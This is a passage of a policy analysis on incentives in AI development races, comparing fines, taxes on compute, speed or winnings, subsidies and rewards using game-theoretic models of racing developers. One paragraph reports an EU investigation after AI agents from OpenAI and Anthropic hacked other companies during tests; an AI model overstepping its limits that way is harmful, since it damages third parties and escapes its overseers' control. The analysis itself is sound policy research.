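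Severe penalties don't work if regulators have no reason to enforce them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models users, AI companies and regulators. In the basic version, a regulator's funding depends on whether people use AI, and users can't tell good regulators from bad ones. Enforcement then costs the regulator money and brings in no extra funding, so it never enforces the rules, however severe the punishment for companies.

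Alalawi and colleagues tested two ways to motivate regulators. One rewards regulators for catching unsafe companies. This has the same weakness as a bounty, because there is nothing to reward when every company complies. The other lets users see each regulator's record and avoid AI systems overseen by a bad one. Regulators then protect their funding by enforcing the rules, which is worthwhile for them if that funding exceeds the cost of enforcement. The researchers found that this second approach led to effective regulation as long as enforcement wasn't too expensive. However, users would need to know which regulator checked a system and how well that regulator had done before, which is a lot to expect.

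### The size of real fines

The European Union's AI Act gives an idea of how real penalties compare with the prize. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or fails to supply information properly on request. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. They include evaluating models and restricting their access to the market.

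At a 60% risk, Alder earns 10 more per round by being reckless than by being careful if it expects Birch to be careful, and 30 more if it expects Birch to be reckless. Over the 67 rounds of the race, the difference adds up to between 7% and 20% of the prize. A fine would have to be at least that large to deter Alder, even if Alder were certain to pay it. With a 60% chance of detection, the fine would have to be between 11% and 33% of the prize.

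If the prize is worth ten years of Alder's turnover, the lower of these figures is about 1.1 years of turnover, or 37 times the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover. Even if the prize is worth only one year's turnover, the maximum fine is less than a third of what is needed. The assumptions are rough, but a 3% fine would be enough on its own only if the prize or the gain from recklessness were much smaller.

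Han and colleagues' results also support this, since their conclusions didn't change when reckless developers sometimes lost a whole round's payoff after being detected. In a short race for a large prize, speed matters far more than current income. The power to restrict a model's market access is therefore likely to be a stronger deterrent than the fine, because it can delay or reduce the prize. But that power covers only the European market, and a company might keep developing the model while selling it elsewhere.

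Punishment is not certain either. In October 2026, the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. Euronews described the case as the first test of the rules in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied, and some argued that its research exemption covered the tests in which the incidents happened (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Companies deciding how careful to be in late 2026 had no example of a fine under these rules to go by.

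In the main scenario of Gan's model, even a larger fine for neglecting safety research would leave most of the danger in place, because companies would still be going too fast. Racing companies in that scenario put 5% of their computing power into safety research. Forcing all of them to raise this to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%, whereas the common rule, which limits capability research instead, lowers it to 4.1%.

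A minimum safety standard that is too weak can leave an AI system less safe than no standard at all. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) shows this in a model of two companies that contribute to the same system at different stages of development. But some standards in the model leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part, and the companies benefit most when the rules cover both stages.

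## Setting a tax on compute, speed or winnings

Unlike a fine, which punishes a company for breaking a rule, a corrective tax lets the company carry out the taxed activity as long as it pays. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets fail when prices leave out part of an activity's cost to society. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that the rate should ideally equal the harm done by one more unit of the activity. At that rate, a company goes ahead only if it gains more than others lose.

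In a race, the harm to others includes the harm to rivals. Take the short race between Alder and Birch at a 20% risk, where each reckless company costs outsiders an average of 35 per round, and suppose the government taxes reckless companies by that amount. If Birch is careful, being reckless earns Alder 120 before the tax and 85 after it, while being careful earns 50. If Birch is reckless, being reckless earns Alder 25 after the tax, while being careful earns almost nothing. Alder therefore stays reckless whatever Birch does. The tax is too low because Alder's recklessness also takes Birch's half of the prize, worth 50 per round. A tax of 85 would cover both losses. Alder would then earn only 35 by being reckless against a careful Birch, less than the 50 it earns by being careful, so it would choose to be careful.

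Such a tax can deter companies even when the danger itself does not, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because a company pays only for its own conduct and can avoid the tax by changing that conduct.

Setting the rate is the hard part. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the harms a tax might address, but call estimates of its probability and cost inherently speculative. They also note that a company may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as before. A government therefore has to tax something measurable that correlates with the danger. Three candidates are computing power (compute), the speed of development and the winnings.

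### A tax on compute

A tax on compute raises its price. To find out what a higher price does to safety, Jensen and colleagues modelled developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Two production functions turn the compute into results:

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute a developer uses for performance and for safety. A and B measure its productivity, while α and β measure how strongly results improve with more compute. The safety level s is now the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so an s of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The trade-off parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, so a larger θ means a larger safety tax.

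Jensen and colleagues chose this form because experiments show that neural networks improve with compute in roughly this way. They found much less research on how safety improves with compute.

Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race.

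Putting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ)·Xₛ^α·Xₚ^(−θβ).

Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's safety odds by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, this factor is 0.84 if θ is 1.5 and 1.19 if θ is 0.5. Suppose Alder and Birch both start with safety odds of 4 to 1, which gives a 64% chance that neither causes a disaster. If both double their compute, this chance falls to 59% when θ is 1.5 and rises to 68% when θ is 0.5.

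A tax works in the opposite direction. If it halves the compute that each company buys without changing how they divide it, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 68% when θ is 1.5 and falls to 59% when θ is 0.5. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that a higher price raises safety only if

θ > α/β,

which means a θ above 1 in this example.

In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues could not solve this version with algebra, so they had a computer find the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values. They accepted the rule because it held in every case they tried, and they describe their findings as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results.

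Nobody knows whether θ is above α/β for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved similarly as the models grew. If that were true of safety in general, a tax on compute might do harm. But Bai and colleagues judged harmlessness by a chatbot's answers to people, which are weak evidence about whether developers could control a much more powerful system.

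A compute tax can backfire because it also makes safety research more expensive. Taxing only the compute that developers spend on performance would avoid this. In the combined equation, halving Xₚ while leaving Xₛ unchanged raises the safety odds by 68% if θ is 1.5 and by 19% if θ is 0.5, and it helps whenever θ is above zero. But the same chips can be used for either purpose, so companies would have a reason to describe capability research as safety research, and tax inspectors would need to know enough about both to catch this.

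The rule also applies only to a price that everyone pays. A discount for one developer changes the gap between competitors as well.

### A charge on speed

Gan's model allows a more direct approach. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research throughout. Racing companies spend 50% and finish in 18 months.

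Under the common rule, all three companies use whichever share maximises their combined payoff. That share is only 0.06%, but they still finish in 69 months because their compute doubles every six months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 5.8%. It falls further, to 4.1%, only if the companies also use 25% of their compute for safety research instead of 5%.

Delay reduces risk here because safety research continues during it. A year of that research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. But delay also means living longer with each dangerous system. In Gan's calibration, if safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would increase the risk, and so would a tax on speed.

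Gan measures the benefit of delay by the fall in cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazards over the whole period. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. At racing speed, a month's delay by all three companies lowers this by about 0.083, or 8.3% a month in Gan's notation, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if this benefit reaches a hurdle of

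Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. κ is decisiveness, measured here by the advantage of arriving a month earlier. Gan sets it at 0.075, which means that a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% and a prize share of 50%, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. It has three parts:

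- Discounting adds 0.25%, because companies prefer to receive their payoff sooner.
- Shared hazard adds 0.5%, because each company counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds.
- The contest adds 7.5%, because a company that arrives earlier is more likely to take the prize from its rivals.

Under the common rule, the hurdle is only the 0.25% for discounting, because the companies still want their payoff soon but must count the whole hazard and cannot get ahead of each other.

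Gan does not work out a charge that would make racing companies keep to the common rule's pace. However, one follows from the model's first-order conditions, which compare the gains and losses from a very small change in speed. Let V be the benefit of a month's delay. A company that finishes a month sooner than its rivals bears an extra hazard of V/N. It gains r from discounting and κπ(N − 1)/N from better odds of winning. With a charge for each month saved, it stops speeding up when

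V/N = r + κπ(N − 1)/N − charge.

The common rule stops at V = r. Substituting this gives

charge = (N − 1)(r + κπ)/N.

With Gan's numbers, the charge is two-thirds of 4%, or about 2.7% of a company's expected payoff for each month earlier it finishes. A company expecting $100 billion would pay about $2.7 billion for the first month. A company that finished in 18 months instead of 69 would lose roughly three-quarters of its expected payoff.

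The charge should apply only to months before the common rule's finishing date. If companies also received 2.7% for every month after that date, they would do best by never finishing.

The contest accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the 2.7%. A tax that made each company pay only for the danger it imposes on the other two would leave the contest in place. Gan considers companies in this position, which take into account all the hazard from their own research but still compete for the prize. They spend 3.1% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 33%, which is much lower than 75% but still far above the 5.8% under the common rule.

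The charge varies a lot between Gan's scenarios:

| Risk at full speed | Length of the race at full speed | Racing hurdle per month | Charge per month of earlier arrival | Risk under the common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 months | 8.3% | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 18 months | 1.7% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 75% | 36 months | 10.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% |

The charge is lower in the 25% case because Gan assumes that companies still spend half their compute on capability research. When the danger is smaller, a weaker contest is enough to explain that spending, and a smaller charge is enough to offset the contest. If the contest were as strong as in the 75% case, the charge would still be 2.7%.

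A government would therefore have to know how much companies gain from a head start. Gan only infers this gain from an assumed racing speed. That speed and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the race takes less than about 13 months at full speed, or the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes companies choose the assumed speed.

The common rule doesn't necessarily set the best pace for society, because it maximises the companies' payoffs, which leave out the harm to outsiders and the benefits to customers. The 69 months are a benchmark for measuring the effect of competition, and a government would need to account for those effects too before choosing a target.

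The charge would also be hard to collect, because nobody knows when a company will finish until it does. In practice, a government would probably have to charge for compute used on capability research. The rate per chip would have to rise steeply as companies slowed down, because extra compute saves more time when a company is using less of it. A company that already uses 50% of its compute this way saves 0.11 months by adding another percentage point, but near the common rule's share of 0.06%, an extra hundredth of a percentage point saves more than a month.

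### A tax on winnings

Instead of charging for speed, governments could make winning less valuable. In Gan's model, each company has a basic value that it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times as much. Suppose a tax takes two-thirds of the prize. The prize's share of everything at stake falls from 50% to 25%, and in Gan's calculations the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. By the first-order calculation above, this has about the same effect as a speed charge of 1.25%.

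To slow a race, the tax has to fall specifically on the prize. A tax that takes the same fraction of a company's basic value and its prize makes winning and losing less valuable in equal proportion, so companies race as hard as before. This suggests that an ordinary tax on corporate profits would have little effect, while a tax on exceptional profits from winning could have a much larger one.

The tax's effect on safety also depends on how the government spends the money. In the original race between Alder and Birch, with an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, a 50% tax on the winner raises Alder's safety from 0.5 to about 0.56 if neither company cares what the revenue pays for. If both value the spending as much as they valued the donations in the earlier windfall example, the tax raises Alder's safety to 0.8.

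The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modelled uses this effect, but companies sign it voluntarily. A clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw),

where τ is the share of the winnings that companies pledge to good causes and w is how bad they consider the donations to be, on a scale where a disaster is 1. With w at 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% halves enmity to 0.45. This equals the gap, so Alder can win with total safety. Although Alder gives away most of its winnings, its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because it no longer risks losing everything. Birch's rises from 0.05 to about 0.41.

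Bova and colleagues found that a leader who knows everyone's capabilities gains from such a clause as long as w is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without the clause. For Alder, this limit is 0.67. Companies that don't yet know who will lead must pledge all their winnings to guarantee total safety, and they are more willing to do so when the race is dangerous. With two companies, enmity at 0.5 and μ at 2, they sign if w is at most 0.4. In the more dangerous race from *Racing to the Precipice*, where enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1, they sign if w is at most about 0.8.

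Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every company signs, so that companies don't wait for others to sign first. They also acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. A tax would not need signatures, but a government might have the same trouble collecting it from such a winner.

A tax on winnings can also reduce investment in the race. Economists have modelled AI development as an all-pay contest, in which competitors bear their research costs whether or not they win. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a company without an active rival succeeds with probability ax/(b + x), where x is the amount of research, a is the highest chance it could reach and b is the difficulty of the problem. Research costs c per unit. If the company does as much research as it can without expecting a loss, a tax rate of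 t lowers that amount to

(1 − t)a/c − b.

When a is 0.8, b is 2 and c is 0.1, the company does 6 units of research without a tax and has a 60% chance of success. A 50% tax lowers its research to 2 units and its chance of success to 40%. With a 75% tax, it does no research.

Taxing all winnings at the same rate discourages safe and dangerous projects alike. A government could instead base the rate on the safety of the winner's system, taking nothing if it is safe and everything if it is very dangerous. Officials would then have to judge the system's safety before anyone had seen it fail, because a disaster might leave nobody to tax.

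A government could use public procurement alongside such a tax. It could offer to buy advanced AI that meets its safety requirements, and bring competing companies into one project. But contracts for less advanced systems act as a second prize. In the all-pay model, a second prize makes companies invest more, because they can earn something without building the system that dominates all others.

### When only one country taxes

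All these taxes work less well if some competitors are abroad and don't pay them. Suppose Alder and Birch are in different countries. If both countries charge the winner 0.1 × (1 − s), Alder's safety rises to 0.595, as in the earlier example. If only Alder's country charges this, its government collects some money but nobody is safer. Alder's safety stays at 0.5, because Birch is just as ready to overtake as it would be without the charge.

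A tax that lowers Alder's capability can increase the risk. If a tax on compute lowers it by 0.18 and Birch pays nothing, the capability gap narrows to 0.27 and Alder's safety falls to 0.3.

If only Birch's country imposes the charge, Alder's safety rises to 0.595. Birch's expected payoff also rises slightly, because Birch was going to lose anyway and a disaster is now less likely. But a government that still hopes its company will catch up is unlikely to make winning less attractive.

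Governments also have a more general reason to tax too little, because a country that taxes its own developer bears most of the cost while other countries share the benefit of a safer race. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three companies reduces risk only 27% as much as a common rule does. Faivre and Cen add that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, which would move the danger there too.

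The countries that host the leading developers could avoid much of this by taxing together. A few countries do most advanced AI research, so an agreement would need few members at first, but other countries could still attract companies by staying out.

### What recent proposals would tax

American politicians proposed many AI taxes in 2025 and 2026, but most were about money and jobs. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for taxing data centres, chips, data, AI companies, automation and wealth. According to its summary, these taxes could be used to raise revenue, make companies pay their fair share, cover the costs that data centres impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power. The summary doesn't mention making AI development less dangerous.

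A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in August 2026 is a typical example. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), it would tax major AI companies on either the value of the tokens (small units of data) their models process or their revenue from AI services, whichever raised more. The rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue and rise with unemployment. A corrective tax on racing would instead rise with the danger. A tax on tokens sold to customers might even make research a relatively more attractive use of a company's chips.

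Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in the companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the money would go towards dividend payments, housing and other public needs. Because the shares would entitle the public to the same fraction of each company's basic value and of any prize it won, the tax would not change the incentive to race in Gan's model, unless the government also used its shares to influence how the companies behaved.

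Taxes on energy come closer to a tax on compute. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists an excise tax on data centres' energy use among several plans to spread the wealth of the AI boom. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax makes both capability and safety research more expensive, so in Jensen and colleagues' model it lowers risk only if θ is above α/β. Companies could also avoid one state's tax by building in another.

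Existing tax breaks make compute cheaper. Ramzanali points out that data centres benefit from sales tax exemptions, lower property taxes and rules that let companies write off equipment sooner. Ending these breaks would raise the cost of compute, so it would have much the same effect on risk as a new compute tax.

A tax meant to raise revenue could still reduce risk if the government spent the money on oversight. Faivre and Cen note that Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that also works on AI testing, at most $10 million for the 2026 budget year. They suggest a tax on the industry could provide steadier funding for audits and enforcement. It might also be easier to pass than other AI laws, because the Senate can approve major tax bills by a simple majority.

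## Rewarding safe development

Competitors can help careful companies go faster instead of slowing reckless ones down. Han and colleagues tested this in the same model they used for punishment. Real companies might do it by sharing knowledge or staff with a rival that takes precautions.

### Careful companies that help each other

A company that gives this help, called a rewarder, always plays SAFE. If its rival played SAFE in the last round, the rewarder raises the rival's speed by b and lowers its own by a. (Here b no longer stands for income from products.) Two rewarders help each other, so both move at speed 1 + b − a.

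Suppose a is 1.5, b is 3 and recklessness gives a speed of 1.5. Two rewarders then each move at 2.5. A careful company that accepts help without giving any moves at 4, while the rewarder that helps it moves backwards. The table shows what each kind of company earns per round at a 60% risk.

| | Against a rewarder | Against a careful company that doesn't reward | Against a reckless company |
|---|---|---|---|
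| Rewarder | 125 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Careful, doesn't reward | 400 | 50 | about 0 |
| Reckless | 60 | 60 | 30 |

If companies are equally likely to meet a rewarder or a reckless company, rewarders average 62.5 and reckless companies average 45, so rewarding tends to spread. For a large prize, rewarding is risk-dominant over recklessness when

(1 + b − a)/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), which rearranges to p > 1 − (1 + b − a)/(3s).

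In this example the threshold is 44%, compared with 78% for careful companies that don't reward anyone. If the boost is only as large as its cost, the threshold stays at 78%.

Rewarders are still rare in the simulations, because a careful company always does at least as well by keeping its speed and accepting help from others. Against an even mix of rewarders and careful companies that don't reward (free riders), a company's average payoff is 62.5 if it rewards and 225 if it doesn't, so free riders replace rewarders. But free riders are careful too, so a few rewarders can turn a reckless industry into a careful one before they disappear. Reckless companies then do better again, averaging 45 against an even mix of free riders and reckless companies, while free riders average 25. The cycle starts over when new rewarders appear.

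In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces recklessness at least as well as rewards do, except when rewards cost the giver a lot and help the recipient much more. When Han and colleagues put punishers and rewarders in the same population, the punishers replaced the rewarders because they accepted help without giving any. The results were similar to those with punishment alone.

Rewards did no harm in the innovation zone, where the companies themselves are better off being reckless. Against an even mix of reckless companies and careful ones that don't reward, a reckless company averages 90 at a 20% risk, while a careful company averages 25. Even if a very large boost let rewarders spread there, free riders would replace them and recklessness would return. Han and colleagues therefore call rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. They suggest strong punishment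 for technologies known to be risky, such as new aeroplane models and medical products.

That advice depends on two assumptions in the model. First, a reward speeds up the receiver more than it slows the giver, so two companies that each give up 1.5 and gain 3 are both faster than a reckless company. This might be realistic for shared knowledge, which slows the giver little, but not for shared staff. Second, speed is dangerous only if a company gains it by skipping precautions. If faster development is dangerous in itself, as in Gan's model, a reward that increases speed adds to the risk it is meant to reduce.

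### A subsidy compared with a tax

A government subsidy doesn't depend on careful companies slowing themselves down, so free riders can't undermine it. This makes it more reliable in the dilemma zone, but it also removes the check that prevented over-regulation in the innovation zone.

In ordinary economics, a tax on a harmful activity and an equal subsidy for avoiding it give a company the same incentive at the margin. In the short race between Alder and Birch at a 20% risk, the earlier tax on recklessness was 85 per round. The government could instead pay each careful company 85. Alder then earns the following per round.

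| | No policy | Tax of 85 | Subsidy of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder reckless, Birch careful | 120 | 35 | 120 |
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 135 |
| Both reckless | 60 | −25 | 60 |
| Alder careful, Birch reckless | about 0 | about 0 | 85 |

With either policy, Alder gains 15 by being careful if Birch is careful, and 25 if Birch is reckless. Both companies therefore choose to be careful.

If a disaster would harm nobody else, this is over-regulation whichever policy the government uses, because the race itself now yields each company 50 per round instead of 60. The subsidy only moves the loss from the companies to taxpayers, who may not notice it. So the claim that only penalties and taxes over-regulate fails outside the model in which competitors reward each other. If a disaster would cost outsiders 3.5 times what a careful company earns, both policies are worthwhile at this risk.

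Once both companies are careful, the tax raises no revenue and costs the government only enforcement, while the subsidy costs 170 per round, or 17,000 over a 100-round race for a prize of 10,000. Even the smallest subsidy that works, just over 70 per round for each company, would cost more than the prize over the same race.

The tax and the subsidy also have opposite effects on entry into the race. Suppose a third company is considering joining, and taking part costs 40 per round. If all three companies are careful, each gets a third of the prize, worth about 33 per round, so the third company stays out under the tax. Under the subsidy it would receive about 118, so it joins. But a company that is reckless while the other two are careful earns 120, so the subsidy that keeps two companies careful is slightly too small to keep three careful.

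Economists have long known this problem from pollution control, where a subsidy can make each factory cleaner but attract so many new factories that total pollution rises. In an AI race, new entrants can also make the existing companies go faster. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan doesn't model subsidies, but a subsidy that drew in one more company would have to make development much safer just to offset the added risk.

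A government can avoid both the subsidy's cost and the entry of new companies by charging every company 85 per round to take part and refunding the careful ones. A careful company then breaks even on the scheme and a reckless one loses 85, as under the tax. Limiting the subsidy to companies already in the race would also prevent entry, but taxpayers would still fund it.

The same trade-off appears in models of ordinary AI products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Fines for accidents and subsidies for safety work both raise investment in safety. Fines reduce profits and may slow adoption, and an overly strict safety standard may drive the supplier out of the market. Subsidies raise profits but need public money, some of which the government could recover by taxing the companies that benefit.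 Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and treats the supplier's exit as harmful, but in a dangerous race, having fewer competitors might be an advantage.

### When safer technology speeds up the race

Paying for safety can also lead to risk compensation, where companies take more risk because the technology has become safer. In Gan's model, companies speed up once safety research has removed some of the danger, because another month of delay is then worth less to them.

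This partly explains why raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The companies respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the model allows, which leaves no compute for customers. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been about 46% according to Gan's equations. Risk compensation cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the extra safety work would otherwise bring.

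Something similar happens if a subsidy makes safety research more productive without increasing the compute it uses:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies keep their old speed | Share of compute they choose for capability research | Risk at the speed they choose | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 50% | 75% | none |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
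| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

In all these cases the subsidy still does more good than harm. Some of the extra speed is also justified. If safety research became more productive, even companies under a common rule would go somewhat faster, because they would have less to gain from waiting.

Safety improvements can do more harm than good if developers were holding back because a technology was too dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two rival states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands well enough to make safer.

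In an example with enmity at 0.3, the states' behavior depends on the chance that deploying the most powerful version of the technology causes a disaster. Above about 20%, neither state deploys that version until it has fully mastered the technology. Between about 17% and 20%, they deploy it sooner if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy it even if one is behind. Research that lowered the chance of disaster per deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore make the states much more reckless and raise the overall risk of disaster. A much larger reduction could outweigh this recklessness, because deployment would rarely cause a disaster.

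Rewarding safe development is more likely to backfire when enmity is low. Bitter rivals are willing to deploy dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Friendlier rivals are more inclined to hold back because of the danger, and safer technology can weaken that restraint. These results describe the safest equilibrium the two states could reach, so they don't depend on the states failing to coordinate on a safer one.

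The companies in Gan's model are already racing as hard as they want to, while the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* may be holding back because of the danger. A government considering a subsidy should therefore find out whether developers are withholding any systems or avoiding any uses for that reason. If they are, a small safety improvement could be worse than none. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can make the technology much safer. They could also work on the safety of a less powerful version, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one.

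### What to pay for

The simplest option is to pay companies for safety research, but they could respond by cutting the safety research they already fund. Suppose a company already uses 5% of its compute for safety, and the government pays for another 5%. The company could move its own 5% to capability research and leave the total amount of safety work unchanged.

The model by Jensen and colleagues illustrates the effect of such a leak, again with α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5. If the whole payment goes to extra safety work, the odds that the company avoids a disaster rise by 41%. They rise by about 18% if half the payment leaks into capability research, and fall by about 7% if all of it does. In this example, a leak mostly wastes public money, because the payment is large compared with the safety budget but small compared with the capability budget.

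A government could subsidize only the safety research a company funds beyond its earlier level of spending. The company would then have a reason to understate its earlier spending, and it could mislabel capability research as safety research, just as it could under a tax. Some work improves both safety and capability. For example, training a model on people's feedback can make it less toxic and more useful to customers. Inspectors could compare the company's records of chip use with the research it produced. Because of risk compensation, they should also check that capability research hasn't grown.

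Public money can also replace private money without anyone cheating. In Tsoy's model, an AI supplier's safety work benefits every business that uses its AI, and those businesses can add safety training of their own. If a business wants 100 units of safety in total and the supplier provides 30, the business adds 70. If a subsidy raises the supplier's contribution to 50, the business adds only 50, and the total is still 100. Subsidising the supplier raises the total only once the businesses have stopped adding anything. Until then, the government would do better to subsidise the businesses.

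Prizes pay for results instead of spending, so they are harder to divert. But a safety prize for the winner alone can backfire, as the earlier bonus of 0.1 × s did. If Alder and Birch can both earn that bonus whether they win or lose, Alder's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.595. This matches the effect of the earlier tax of 0.1 × (1 − s), because Birch now gives up the 0.1 bonus for total safety if it cuts corners to overtake. However, the government pays Birch the full bonus for losing safely, which could attract other companies with no chance of winning.

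A prize for a safety method that everyone can use would avoid this problem, as long as judges can test the method. Government purchasing has a similar advantage because the buyer can test a system before paying for it. Contracts could favour weaker systems that developers understand well, which would fit the advice in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. However, as the all-pay model showed, a market for less advanced systems can also draw more investment into the race.

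### Paying for tests and warnings

Governments could pay for safety testing, or reward companies that publish the dangers they find. However, rivals can also learn about a company's progress from its warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish it. Publication lets outsiders protect themselves, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. But advanced laboratories find such evidence more often, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up.

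Suppose 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks it is at least 50% likely to be facing an advanced one. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. If a laboratory gains 1 from publishing, including any subsidy, 6% of laboratories with evidence publish it, and the rival speeds up after a quarter of the warnings.

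If a subsidy raises the gain from 1 to 2, the share that publishes doubles to 12%. The rival now speeds up after half of the warnings instead of a quarter, so it speeds up four times as often. Suppose each warning lowers the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points and each speed-up raises it by 4. On average, a warning then lowers the risk by 1 point before the subsidy rises and has no net effect afterward. A government that counted warnings would think the subsidy had worked. Checking which laboratories published them would not reveal the problem either, because the mix of advanced and less advanced laboratories would be the same.

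The subsidy that minimises risk is therefore limited. It is zero unless the laboratory would lose fairly little from an accident, because a laboratory with more at stake already has enough reason to warn people. Ding found that voluntary warnings without any outside reward always lower the risk if the laboratory publishes only to prevent a shared accident. Adding a confidential channel can also make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning.

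It is hard to tell how often this happens. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started a project to help defenders fix them. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. Ding notes that we can't tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release plans. There is clearer evidence that companies react to news of progress in general. For example, OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

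### The scale of public funding

Public programmes are small compared with what leading AI companies spend. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, with grants of up to £1 million. Faivre and Cen put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's 2026 budget at no more than $10 million. Leading AI companies spend billions of dollars on computing, so sums like these couldn't come close to raising their safety research from 5% of compute to 25%.

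Unlike payments to companies, small grants to outside researchers don't free any of a company's own chips for capability research. But the researchers still need time to catch up with the systems they study. *Against racing to AGI* points out that much safety research consists of evaluating the risks of AI systems, and that a faster race leaves less time for this work at each level of capability. A faster race also gives companies a reason to move their staff and AI systems from safety to capability research. A grant therefore buys less safety in a fast race than in a slower one.

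## Choosing which developer to subsidise

Governments often help particular AI companies with cheap computing power or investment, which changes the gap between competitors. Jensen and colleagues studied this effect by lowering the price of compute for one developer in their model while its rival paid full price.

### Very large and very small subsidies

In this model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Jensen and colleagues plotted the chance of a safe outcome as one developer's price fell towards zero and its rival's stayed the same. Unless the safety–performance trade-off was weak, this chance first fell and then climbed towards 100%.

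A small discount on compute lets the favoured developer improve its system's performance, which makes the system harder to keep safe, while the rival is still close enough to compete. With a very large discount, the rival can hardly compete, so the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety rather than performance.

The simpler race between Alder and Birch, with enmity at 0.9 and a capability gap of 0.45, has a similar pattern. If a government helps Birch just enough to draw level, neither company takes any safety precautions and disaster is certain. To win with total safety, Birch would need three times as much help, raising its capability by 1.35, while Alder would need an increase of only 0.45.

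The result for very large subsidies depends on the prize staying the same size however good the winner's system is. If better systems earn more, the favoured developer has a reason to keep spending on performance after its rival has dropped out, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim then no longer strictly holds. AI companies do earn more from better models, so the result gives little reason to expect a dominant company to be careful.

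Fudenberg and Koh give a better reason to expect it, because the leader in their model has future profits to protect. In one equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. Help that widens the lead would therefore let the leader pause for longer, and help for the follower would shorten the pause.

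### Two companies and one budget

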